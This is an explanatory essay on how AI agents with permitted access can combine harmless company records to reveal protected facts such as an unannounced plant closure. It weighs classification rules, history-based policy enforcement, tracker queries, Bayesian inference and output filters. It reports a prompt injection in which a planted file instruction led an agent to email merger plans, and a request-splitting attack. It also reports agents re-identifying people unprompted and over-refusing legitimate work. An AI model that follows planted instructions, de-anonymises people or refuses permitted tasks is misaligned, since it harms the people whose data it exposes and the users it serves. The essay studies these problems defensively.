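s > ℓ(d₁) ⊔ ℓ(d₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₙ)

Here ⊔ is again the join of labels, and > means that one label dominates another and differs from it. For the four records about the plant, the right-hand side is ⟨Internal, ∅⟩, and it would be the same for four thousand such records. The planner's label dominates it, so the read rule lets her read any collection of Internal documents that have no compartment. Lists of readers have the same weakness, because if all employees may open each record, the intersection of the lists includes all employees.

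Reviewing every combination of documents in advance to label the dangerous ones would be impractical. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need 139 hours for the pairs and more than five years, working day and night, for the groups of three. The plant closure involves four records, and 1,000 documents contain about 41 billion groups of four.

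Reviewing combinations of systems is much easier than reviewing combinations of documents. If the agent can search 30 systems, checking all 435 pairs at two minutes each would take less than two working days. There are 4,060 groups of three. Reviewers could find that recruiting records and property records need care when combined, but they would miss two unusual documents that are sensitive together for reasons specific to those documents.

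The agent also creates collections that nobody would have thought to review. No folder had held those four records together before the planner asked her question. Tallam cites an attack that exploits such combinations by breaking a legitimate-looking request into harmless subtasks that together violate the organization's policy. The attack succeeded in 71 percent of attempts across 14 business scenarios, but only some of its methods rely on aggregation, so this isn't a failure rate for aggregation alone.

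### Raising the labels of the parts

The oldest remedy is to protect some of the individual items. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Quist, a classification officer at the American nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued that officials should never classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance. His premise was that nobody can divide a secret completely into unclassified pieces, so if such a compilation reveals a secret, at least one of its items was wrongly left unclassified.

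The Atomic Energy Commission had applied similar reasoning to production records in 1959, in a bulletin that Quist quotes. One record showed a minor quantity of material, but enough of them revealed a significant total. The commission's solution was to give enough records the higher classification that nobody could assemble the total from the rest. If any k of n records reveal the secret, at most k − 1 may keep the lower label, so the number to raise is

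n − k + 1

Suppose any three of the four records would make a reader suspect that the plant is closing. The manufacturer must then raise the labels on 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 of them. The calendar holds are an easy choice, since a calendar can show a manager as busy without naming the outplacement firm. The second record is harder to choose because recruiters, the warehouse crew and the planner each need one of the remaining three for their work. Whichever record the manufacturer picks, it must arrange access for people who used to have it automatically. If it raises these labels only at this plant, the change could also lead readers to suspect the closure.

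Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does none either, because zeros add up to zero. This works only if the damage from each item is independent of the others, and it isn't when the damage comes from an association. Quist accepts that associations can be secret, but treats them as a separate matter from compilation. He makes a better, practical argument that classifying a compilation is futile if an adversary can easily get the items and compile them independently. This argument is weaker inside a company, because outsiders can't open Internal files, but it does apply to the planner, who could open all four records by hand.

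### Walls and quotas

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), proposed a rule that limits what a person may read based on what they have already read. They wrote it for financial analysts who advise competing clients. Each client's files form a dataset, and the datasets of competitors form a conflict class. An analyst may start with any client. After she opens a file from Bank A, she may read more about Bank A or about an oil company, but she may not open anything from Bank B.

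The manufacturer could treat the plant's openings, property records, outplacement holds and service contracts as four competing datasets. Because the agent read the service contract to answer the planner's first question, the wall would block her access to the other three, and her second question would bring up only the contract.

Blocking the second dataset keeps the closure secret, but it restricts the plant manager too much. He hires staff and deals with suppliers in the same week, and the wall would let him see records for only one of those jobs. Any two of these records are very weak evidence of the closure, so a better rule for the plant would allow two and block the third.

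Brewer and Nash also anticipated a way around the wall. An analyst who advises Bank A and the oil company could copy Bank A's figures into the oil company's files, where an analyst who advises Bank B might read them. A second rule therefore restricts where people may write after reading a client's confidential files. An agent's shared memory could leak information in the same way. If the agent stores a note about the lease after a session with one employee, it could give the note to another employee who has reached the limit.

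Quotas work better when a collection is sensitive because of its size. If the directory lists 5,000 people and each employee may look up 20 numbers a day, one employee would need 250 days to copy it. The software has to count entries rather than questions, because an employee could request the whole directory in a single question. However, 250 employees working together could still copy it in one day. A quota also can't protect the plant closure, because any limit low enough to stop an agent from reading four records would make the agent useless for most questions.

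### Rules over the whole history of a task

To enforce a rule about combinations, a system has to track what an answer is based on, even when several agents did the reading. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that keeps this history as a dependency graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow connects two points if the later event depends on the earlier one.

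Before an agent acts, PCAS traces the proposed action's dependencies backward to collect everything that led to it. An ordinary program then checks this history against a set of rules and allows or blocks the action. The rules are written in a language based on Datalog, a logic language that can follow dependency chains of any length, so a fact stays in the history even after three agents have summarized it.

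For the manufacturer, let T(a) be the set of record types about one plant in the history of action a, including any record that a itself would read. Only the four types in the closure example count. The company could block the action if

|T(a)| ≥ 3

The check must cover replies as well as reads. If the planner's agent again divides the search among four other agents, each one reads a single record and has no others in its history, so every read passes. The four records appear together only in the reply from the planner's agent.

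PCAS hasn't been tested with a rule like this. The closest rule from Palumbo and colleagues blocks outside email only when an agent's history includes both untrusted text and sensitive internal data. In the test, a company file contained a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address. An agent instructed not to make such disclosures sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule in force, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time. The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

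The best-known result for PCAS is a rise in policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent on six customer service tasks, such as cancelling a flight or changing an order. The researchers ran three models five times on each task, both with and without PCAS, for 90 runs each way. The models passed 43 runs when the policy was only in their instructions and 84 when PCAS enforced it.

These percentages measure completed tasks. By design, no run with PCAS could break a rule the researchers had coded, and they attribute the six remaining failures to mistakes such as charging the wrong payment method. The researchers also chose each task to provoke a particular violation, so the improvement on ordinary requests would probably be smaller. GPT-5.2 did worse at booking flights with PCAS, passing two of five runs instead of four. Enforcement added about 20 percent to the average running time. The result is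 good evidence that a program can enforce rules that models break, but none of the six tasks involved a sensitive collection, and someone still has to identify the dangerous combination and write the rule.

When PCAS blocks an action, it also tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. This helped in the customer service tasks, but it would be dangerous here. If the agent were told that the four records together reveal a closure, it could repeat that to the planner. The manufacturer would need to leave out the reason and have the agent write its answer in a fresh context with at most two of the record types.

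### Split questions and later visits

The planner can avoid a rule that covers only one conversation by starting another. She can also ask about two of the records and have a colleague ask about the other two. How well the rule works therefore depends on whether it tracks requests across conversations and across users.

| History counted | Planner asks for all four today | She asks for two today and two next week | She and a colleague ask for two each |
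|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation | Blocked at the third | She gets all four | They get all four |
| Everything she has read | Blocked at the third | Blocked at the third | They get all four |
| Everything her team has read | Blocked at the third | Blocked at the third | Blocked at the third, if the colleague is on her team |
| Everything anyone in the company has read | Blocked at once | Blocked at once | Blocked at once |

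The last row, a single history for the whole company, is unworkable. Recruiters, the warehouse crew and purchasing staff have each read one of the records for their jobs, so the company had reached the limit before the planner asked anything. A history shared by a team is little better, because one colleague's routine work can use up another's access.

In the American case *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), which Quist recounts, a reporter asked for readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. An Army regulation said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court ordered their release, pointing out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused. An appeals court sided with the Army, which had meanwhile changed its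 regulation to raise the classification of a single unit's ratings from unclassified to Confidential.

The manufacturer's most sensible choice is to count everything each employee has read. The history has to include files she opened without the agent and last as long as the secret does, because she won't forget the lease notice after a week. Counting won't stop two colleagues from telling each other what they've read. The company could look for groups of accounts that divide up a sensitive set, but that search would also flag many innocent colleagues who work on the same plant. The reading histories are a sensitive collection too, since they show what every employee has been looking into.

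### The mosaic theory and its critics

American lawyers call the reasoning behind such restrictions the mosaic theory. It holds that an adversary can combine harmless pieces of information to learn a secret, so the government may withhold the pieces. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic".

The theory can justify withholding almost any fact, because almost any fact could complete a picture for someone who holds the other pieces. The official who withholds it can't describe that picture in public without disclosing the secret, and the requester can't prove that no such picture exists. David Pozen made this case in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. He accepted that the theory is basically valid, but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were impossible to disprove and invited abuse, particularly after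 September 11, 2001. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. In 2003, for example, an appeals court had let the Justice Department withhold the names of people detained after the attacks, partly because a complete list might help terrorists reconstruct the investigation.

Judges have not always deferred to agencies that classify collections of unclassified information. In a 1976 case that Quist describes, the Department of Defense had begun to classify an index of unclassified report titles because the titles together might reveal the direction of military research. A court ordered the release of every unclassified entry, which in effect meant the whole index. In 1987, an appeals court accepted this reasoning for a similar publication but sent the case back to determine whether many of the entries were also in a catalog that anyone could read in a public library.

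The spread of computer networks gives officials more reason to invoke the theory that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. Because of the large volume of data on its networks, the Navy told its classifiers in July 2008 to consider compilation when updating their guides, FAS reported. FAS called classification by compilation a disputed policy that is open to misuse because it relies even more on subjective judgment than ordinary classification does.

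The manufacturer could make the same mistake. The canteen at the planner's plant publishes its menus three months ahead, and they stop at the end of February. The menus are harmless on their own, but they are part of the mosaic, as are the cleaning schedule and the list of parking permits. If the personnel department may withhold anything that adds to the mosaic, it can withhold nearly every record about the plant.

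A combination rule can also hide things that people ought to know. Ten minor accident reports might together show that one press is dangerous, and a company that disliked this conclusion could call the collection sensitive. Obama's order prohibits classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. A company needs the same prohibition for its combination rules.

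### What a disciplined rule would require

The cases and official rules suggest that anyone who wants such a restriction should have to name the records, the association they reveal and the harm that disclosing it would cause. They should also check whether the intended readers can already get the same association elsewhere, as the court asked in 1987. The canteen menu would then stay public unless someone could explain what it adds to the other records.

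The restriction should cover the combination and leave the individual records available. A 1978 case in Quist's account suggests another way to keep it narrow, which is to release the collection without the association that makes it sensitive. A court let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its study titles, but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. This wouldn't help with the planner's question, because she asked about February and would know the month even if the agent left out every date.

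Someone must also be able to object to these rules. Obama's order encourages people with authorized access to challenge a classification they consider improper, and requires agencies to protect them from retribution. The planner can't challenge a rule she isn't allowed to know about, so the company should have someone outside the closure team review each rule and a record of the answers it blocked.

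A precise rule can reveal the secret it protects. Suppose the manufacturer restricts combinations of records only for the planner's plant, which is about to close. When she asks her agent about changes at another plant, she gets records from four systems, but the same question about her own plant returns records from only two. The difference shows her that something is happening at her plant, so the rule undermines the effort to keep the memo's contents from her.

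The remedy is to apply the same rule to every plant at all times, whether or not the board is planning a closure. Its entry might look like this.

| What the rule must state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Association | Hiring, property, maintenance and outplacement are changing at the same plant |
| Records covered | Three or more of these four types, about one plant |
| Harm | Staff learn of a closure or sale before the company is ready to meet its legal duties to them |
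| People exempt | Those whose assigned tasks require the combination, such as plant managers |
| What stays available | Each record by itself, and any two types together |
| Who decides | The people responsible for HR and LEGAL, with an outside reviewer |
| Expiry | One year, unless they renew it |

The rule now treats the planner the same way whichever plant she asks about, and the administrator who maintains it doesn't have to know about the closure. But employees at plants that are staying open also lose some useful answers. The manufacturer can estimate how many by running the rule in record-only mode for a few weeks. If nearly all the answers it would have blocked were to ordinary questions about hiring and repairs, the company should narrow the rule or drop it.

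## Inferring a protected fact from permitted documents

A combination rule covers only the records that someone thought to list. The planner could also infer the closure from records outside the rule, such as canteen menus that stop at the end of February, or from a remark she overheard in the car park.

Researchers call such a route to a secret an inference channel. One exists when the facts a reader may see, together with what the reader already knows, make a protected fact certain or much more probable. Let s be the protected fact, F the permitted facts and K the reader's outside knowledge. There is an inference channel if

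P(s | F, K) is much larger than P(s | K)

where P(s | K) is the probability of s for someone who knows only K. The manufacturer decides what goes into F, but it can't control K or even find out what each employee knows. Nearly every defense therefore depends on a guess about K.

### Denning's tracker

Database researchers first encountered this problem in systems that publish statistics about people but keep each person's record secret. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that harmless-looking statistics retain small traces of the data behind them, and that anyone who compares enough of them can recover facts about one person. The obvious protection is to refuse questions that cover very few people, but Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that a questioner can almost always get around it.

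Suppose the manufacturer has a payroll database that covers eight people and returns only counts and totals. It rejects any query that covers fewer than two people or more than six.

| Employee | Department | Site | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Engineering | Plant | 62,000 |
| Bruno | Engineering | Plant | 58,000 |
| Carl | Engineering | Plant | 66,000 |
| Dora | Engineering | Head office | 91,000 |
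| Emil | Purchasing | Plant | 49,000 |
| Fay | Purchasing | Head office | 55,000 |
| Gus | Purchasing | Head office | 53,000 |
| Hana | Purchasing | Head office | 60,000 |

Someone who can't see this table wants Dora's salary and knows that she is an engineer at head office. The database refuses to give the total for engineers at head office, because it covers one person. So the questioner asks for the total for all engineers, then for engineers at the plant, and subtracts:

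277,000 − 186,000 = 91,000

The same two groups contain four and three people, which confirms that the difference is one person's salary. The condition "engineers at the plant" is a tracker because it isolates Dora by excluding her.

That tracker works only against Dora. A general tracker works against every group that is too small to ask about. It can be any condition T that splits the database into two parts, each at least twice the minimum size, which here means four people. If q(X) is the total for everyone who meets condition X, and C is the forbidden condition, then

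q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

Adding the answers to the two "or" questions counts everybody once and the people in C one extra time. Subtracting the answers for the two parts of the database leaves only C. With purchasing as T, the result is again 308,000 + 277,000 − 217,000 − 277,000 = 91,000, and each of the four questions covers four or five people.

A questioner can also infer a protected fact by asking the same question at two different times. If someone gets the total salary for engineers the day before a new engineer joins and again the day after, the difference is the newcomer's salary. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies update their databases continually and that each change can alter what an agent's answers reveal.

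### How a refusal can reveal the answer

Suppose the payroll database also reports the highest salary in a group, but refuses whenever the true answer would reveal what one person earns. It reports that the highest salary among the three plant engineers, Ada, Bruno and Carl, is 66,000. The questioner then asks for the highest salary of Ada and Bruno. If one of them earned 66,000, the database could safely answer, because the questioner wouldn't know which. The true answer is 62,000, which would show that Carl earns 66,000, so the database refuses. But it would refuse only if neither Ada nor Bruno earned 66,000, so the questioner can infer Carl's salary from the refusal.

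The remedy is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret. The database would refuse the question about Ada and Bruno whenever at least one possible answer could expose someone, even when the true answer would be harmless. The refusal then reveals nothing about the secret, but the database refuses more questions.

### The plant closure and Bayes' rule

Most secrets in a company don't come out by subtraction. Each of the four records at the plant only makes the closure more probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

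odds afterward = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a record if the plant is closing, divided by the probability of finding it if the plant is staying open. Suppose the planner initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the plant is closing, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then reads three of the records. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented.

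| Record | Probability if the plant is closing | Probability if it is staying open | Likelihood ratio | Her suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused openings | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| Cancelled service contract | 60% | 20% | 3 | 39% |
| Calendar holds with the outplacement firm | 50% | 10% | 5 | 76% |

The final odds are 60 to 19 (4 × 3 × 5 = 60), which is a probability of 76 percent. No single record would have taken her above 21 percent, so a manager who judged only one would rightly call it weak evidence.

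If the company hides the calendar holds, which are the strongest record, her suspicion rises no higher than 39 percent. A rule that lets employees see any two types of record, such as the rule for sensitive combinations, protects less in the worst case, because the two strongest records together give odds of 20 to 19, or 51 percent.

These results depend on how strongly she suspects the closure before she sees the records. Suppose a newspaper has reported that the manufacturer will close one of its four plants. Her suspicion then starts at 25 percent, and the three records raise it to 95 percent. If the system withholds the calendar holds, it reaches 80 percent.

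Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the records are independent once we know whether the plant is closing. A cost-cutting drive would break this assumption, because it could both pause hiring and end service contracts at a plant that is staying open. Suppose that among plants that stay open but have paused hiring, half have also cancelled a service contract. The ratio for the contract then falls from 3 to 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and her final suspicion falls from 76 to 56 percent.

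Coincidences can have the opposite effect. The warehouse lease and the service contract both end in February. A closure would explain the match, while two unrelated agreements would end in the same month about one time in twelve. The matching dates could therefore have a likelihood ratio of up to 12, higher than for any record in the table. The ratio is probably lower, because many contracts end with a quarter or a financial year.

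An agent's refusal to answer can also be evidence of a protected fact. Suppose the agent declines to discuss a plant's future 90 percent of the time when a closure is planned and 3 percent of the time otherwise. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 30, so a single one would raise a user's estimate of the chance of a closure from 5 to 61 percent.

### An experiment with divided company data

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested inference on invented data arranged much like a company's. In each of 119 scenarios, several agents guard one table each. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might list purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. By questioning all three agents, an attacking agent can learn that a named customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition.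 It can then infer that he is checking himself for one, a fact that none of the tables contains.

The researchers also included harmless conclusions that require several tables, so that a defense can't do well by blocking everything. They gave the attacker, the model Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of what to ask. The leak rates are therefore close to the highest this attacker could achieve, since a real attacker would first have to come up with the plan.

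Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of secrets protected, then the percentage of harmless questions that still got a correct answer.

| What the guarding agents take into account | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own table | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| The list and the earlier questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
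| The list, the questions and an estimate of what the asker knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| The list and the questions, with several votes by one agent | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| The list and the questions, with a vote by all agents, which share their histories | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

A record of earlier questions helped GPT-5 a great deal but did not help Qwen3-32B, apparently because Qwen3-32B could not infer what the questions revealed together. Asking the agents to estimate what the asker knew protected far more secrets, but it reduced the two weaker models' rate of useful answers by 12 or 13 percentage points. The shared vote, in which one vote to block was enough, avoided that reduction. Even so, the best combination of model and defense correctly handled both the secret and the matching harmless question in only 62 percent of pairs.

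Nearly all these defenses relied on a list of dangerous combinations, so the experiment provides little evidence about secrets that nobody has foreseen. The agents also faced an outside questioner, whereas the planner's own agent collects the records and draws the conclusion for her. To use the shared vote, the manufacturer would have to put the guards in the recruiting, facilities, calendar and purchasing systems and let them compare what each had given her.

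### Experiments on data about individuals

Two further experiments mostly concern people rather than company plans. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can identify the people behind anonymous records. They began with film ratings that Netflix had released without names, which specialists had already matched to real people using a purpose-built algorithm. The agents were given a few of one person's ratings, with the stars and dates partly scrambled, and had to find that person's record among 1,000.

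Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3 percent of the time. The older algorithm found it 56.0 percent of the time, or 60.2 percent with a wider tolerance for dates. Given eight ratings, both models and the algorithm succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The agents had only a general instruction to compare films, star ratings, dates and overall patterns.

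The same researchers gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent named ten of the users, and the researchers confirmed each name from public sources. They had picked histories that mentioned many places, jobs and unusual interests, so the one-in-four rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

Their most useful test for a company uses invented business records. An agent receives two tables of ten people each, one with names and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. In some runs the user asks only an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77 percent of these runs, o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent.

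An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to between 0 and 7 percent, but task completion also fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drop in task completion was much larger when the user named a person to look for. In that case, Claude 4.5 almost stopped identifying people, but its task completion fell from 99 to 45 percent because it also refused legitimate comparisons.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can find out about someone on the public web. The agent starts with a name and an employer. It searches, discards irrelevant results, adds what it learns to a profile, and searches again to fill any gaps. The researchers ran it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and compared it with human experts.

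| Investigator | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Building a profile with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. Some of the facts did not appear in any single source. One volunteer in a second group of 30 had posted about cafes near work in one city, weekends in another city, and expensive restaurants in both. The agent inferred the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income, and the volunteer confirmed all three.

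The test with invented business records applies well to a real company. Suppose the personnel department runs an anonymous staff survey and asks the agent whether people with long commutes are less satisfied. If the agent can also read the personnel files, it might name a dissatisfied employee in passing.

The web-profile results apply less well to the planner's agent. Academics leave an unusual amount of public material, and the profiling agent knew whose profile it was building, whereas nobody tells the planner's agent to look for a closure. On the other hand, a company's files are better organized than the web, and the planner's agent may open thousands of them. None of the three experiments asked an agent to infer an unannounced decision from a working company's files, so how often this happens is unknown.

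### Defenses that change what the reader gets

Lahjouji and Colaco rank the deduction of protected facts over a session as one of the two agent privacy risks that are least protected against. Older remedies were developed for databases, and the most direct is to audit past queries. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton stated the aim that no series of questions should be enough to deduce exact information about one person.

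For totals, a program can enforce this exactly. It treats each answer as an equation with the salaries as unknowns, and refuses a question if its answer would let someone solve for any one salary. After giving out the total for all engineers, it would refuse the total for engineers at the plant. This method assumes that the questioner knows only the database's answers. If the program gives out the total for Fay and Gus, each of them can subtract their own salary and learn the other's.

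Documents can't be reduced to equations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares agents to trackers but warns that neither query auditing nor added noise can be applied to them directly, because agents combine varied and changing material by reasoning in ordinary language. A company can still keep a history for each employee and count record types, as it would for a sensitive collection, but it can't prove that the history is safe.

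Withholding selected records works only if readers can't get the same facts elsewhere. The company can remove the calendar holds from the planner's results, but she may have seen the outplacement consultants sign in at reception.

The agent can also blur a record by giving a coarser answer. If it says only that the lease and the contract end in the first half of the year, the chance of an innocent match rises from about one in twelve to one in two, and the ratio for the match drops from 12 to 2. This works only if readers have no more precise source and can't combine too many blurred ones. In the Netflix test, eight ratings were still enough to identify a subscriber after the researchers had shifted the dates by up to three weeks. Blurring also makes the answer less useful to the planner, who can't schedule maintenance with "the first half of the year".

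False cover data makes plants that are staying open look as if they might close. If the company put invented outplacement meetings into calendars elsewhere, so that 25 percent of the plants staying open had them instead of 10 percent, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2 and her final suspicion from 76 to 56 percent. The method works only if nobody can check the records, but managers at the other plants would notice meetings they never arranged and might start to fear for their own plants. Other agents would also use the false records in honest work. Chen and colleagues planted false facts and misleading instructions on personal web pages, which disrupted their agent in at most 0.23 percent of attempts. Real steps, such as pausing hiring at every plant for a month, would be more convincing cover, but they would cost money.

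Adding random noise to answers is a milder form of falsehood, because the company can tell users it does this. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* (2000) studies noise as a deterrent to trackers and describes the administrator's task as giving legitimate users as much access as possible while keeping the risk of disclosure acceptable. If the database shifts each total by a few thousand, the subtraction gives only a rough figure for Dora. The database must give the same shifted answer whenever a question is repeated, or users can average out the noise.

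### Differential privacy and outside knowledge

Differential privacy can limit one record's effect on an answer by adding noise to the answer, and it can also limit a record's effect on a trained model. It is the only defense that makes no assumption about K. Whatever the reader already knows, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule for whether a particular record is present cannot exceed e^ε for any one answer. With ε = 1, an answer can raise a suspicion of 5 percent to at most 12.5 percent. The limits multiply across answers, so three such answers could raise it to 51 percent.

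In practice, systems that search documents need a looser limit. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, describes a system that answers hundreds of questions with ε at about 10, where simple accounting would require about 1,000. The system retires each document from search once the document has used up its privacy budget. But e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so even this guarantee rules out little. It would allow a suspicion to rise from 5 to 99.9 percent, though the actual leak may be far smaller.

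Differential privacy's guarantee also covers one record at a time, while the closure has left traces in many. It doesn't prevent conclusions from general patterns either. *Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Jane Doe, who has osteoarthritis. People with that condition may be more likely to smoke, but this doesn't show that her medical note records her as a smoker. Differential privacy limits only how much her note adds to what someone can infer about her.

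The attack in *Fragments to Facts* tries to isolate that addition in models fine-tuned on medical notes. Given a few terms from a patient's note, it compares the probability the model assigns to another term with the probability assigned by a similar model that wasn't trained on the note. With one model, the attack flagged 9.5 percent of the terms that were in the notes and 2 percent of those that weren't, a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. A flag is therefore about as informative as the calendar holds in the closure example.

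Differential privacy suits questions about pay totals or average sick leave, where a slightly wrong number does no harm. It is little help to the planner, who needs the true end date of one contract.

### Checking the answer before it goes out

A company can also leave the sources unchanged and inspect what the agent writes. The simplest filter looks for text copied from protected documents. Liu and colleagues tested one that removed any short sequence of words matching a protected source, using 192 documents with three hidden facts each. The filter eliminated long copied passages, but a questioner who could adapt to the replies still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B within three questions. The figure was only 3.3 percent after one question, so a one-question test would have made the filter seem much more effective than it was.

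Most research wouldn't have detected this. Of the 118 studies in the survey, only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked, and only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them. Only 16 considered an authorized user like the planner.

A better filter would judge meaning by asking a separate model what a reader could deduce. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works this way. Personal assistants answered routine messages for invented users whose stored records showed facts such as diabetes or money trouble. In one example, an assistant replies to a travel coordinator about a hotel booking and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The reply never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator, who knows the user through work, could guess it. Another model read only the replies and made up to three guesses about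 each sender.

Even when told not to overshare, the assistants revealed a good deal by implication. In these figures, a case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. The rates for inferred facts exclude guesses that the other model would have made without the sensitive records.

| Assistant | Stated the sensitive fact | Allowed a reader to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
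| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

More reasoning time didn't reliably help GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither did removing the name of the condition from its records. These assistants had access to the secret, as would an agent working for someone on the plant closure team. That agent could reveal the closure by leaving one plant out of a training schedule.

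Huang and colleagues suggest that a separate model could rewrite such replies before they are sent, though they didn't test this. The defense assumes that the judging model has the same background knowledge as the reader. Their judging model had only general knowledge, and a colleague at the plant would guess the protected fact more accurately. The manufacturer could add local rumors to the model's information, but these would always lag behind what employees had heard.

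If a judge checks its guesses against the closure memo and blocks an answer only when the guess is right, the block confirms the guess. The judge should therefore block any answer that points strongly to an unannounced closure at any plant, whether or not one is planned.

### The clever employee

An agent that reads only what the planner is allowed to read may not create a new risk for the company. A clever employee could always have found the four records and drawn the same conclusion, and nobody would have called it a breach.

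That is true of an employee who already suspects something and has time to search, but the agent lets more people reach the conclusion. In the web experiment, the human experts took about 71 seconds for each correct fact, and the agent with GPT-4o took about 5. Suppose 400 people work at the plant and 1 percent of them, or four people, would have worked out the closure by hand. If one in ten asks the agent a question that leads it to volunteer the conclusion, 40 people know, and most of them suspected nothing beforehand. Similarly, the agents that named people during ordinary analysis hadn't been asked to identify anyone.

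The objection shows that the company can't blame the planner. It also suggests that secrets that leave many traces were always less secure than they looked.

Because the agent works quickly, the company can also use it to check what its own records reveal. Chen and colleagues offer their agent as a way for people to audit their own exposure, and some volunteers used its reports to get pages taken down. Someone on the closure team could likewise use an account with the planner's permissions, ask about every plant, and see what the agent infers. The team could then give the calendar holds neutral titles, delay the notice on the lease, or bring the announcement forward. This works better than filtering answers because it changes the records before anyone reads them, with or without an agent, though it doesn't address what people hear at reception.

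### Whether the agent should draw the conclusion

Suppose the records stay as they are, and the planner asks what else will change in February. The agent could list all four changes without saying what they suggest. Some readers would miss the connection, but listing four changes at one plant in the same winter makes it almost explicit. The agent therefore protects little by withholding the conclusion unless it also leaves out some of the records.

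A better reason for restraint is that the agent may be wrong. In the invented figures, 24 percent of plants with all three of the records in the table stay open. An agent that announced closures from such evidence would frighten the staff of about one plant that is staying open for every three that are closing.

However, the planner has a legitimate reason to want the answer, and the kind of reasoning that reveals a closure can also reveal a dangerous press or an unlawful practice. An agent that generally refuses to connect facts would be a poor tool. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, agents that tried to guess the asker's purpose refused to answer many harmless questions.

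It seems best to have a narrow rule that the agent shouldn't volunteer guesses about unannounced decisions on closures, sales or dismissals, at any plant and at any time. The agent should openly acknowledge this rule if someone asks. Because the rule applies whether or not a closure is planned, the planner can't infer one from the agent's silence. The rule should exempt safety problems and possible violations of law.

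If she lays out the four records herself and asks what they could mean, the agent should help her. She already has the facts, so a refusal would protect almost nothing. The agent can list a plant closure alongside the innocent explanations and point out that a cost-cutting drive would explain several of the records. It must not tell her that the plant is safe, because it has read nothing that would justify saying so and she may rely on the answer when deciding whether to sign a lease of her own.
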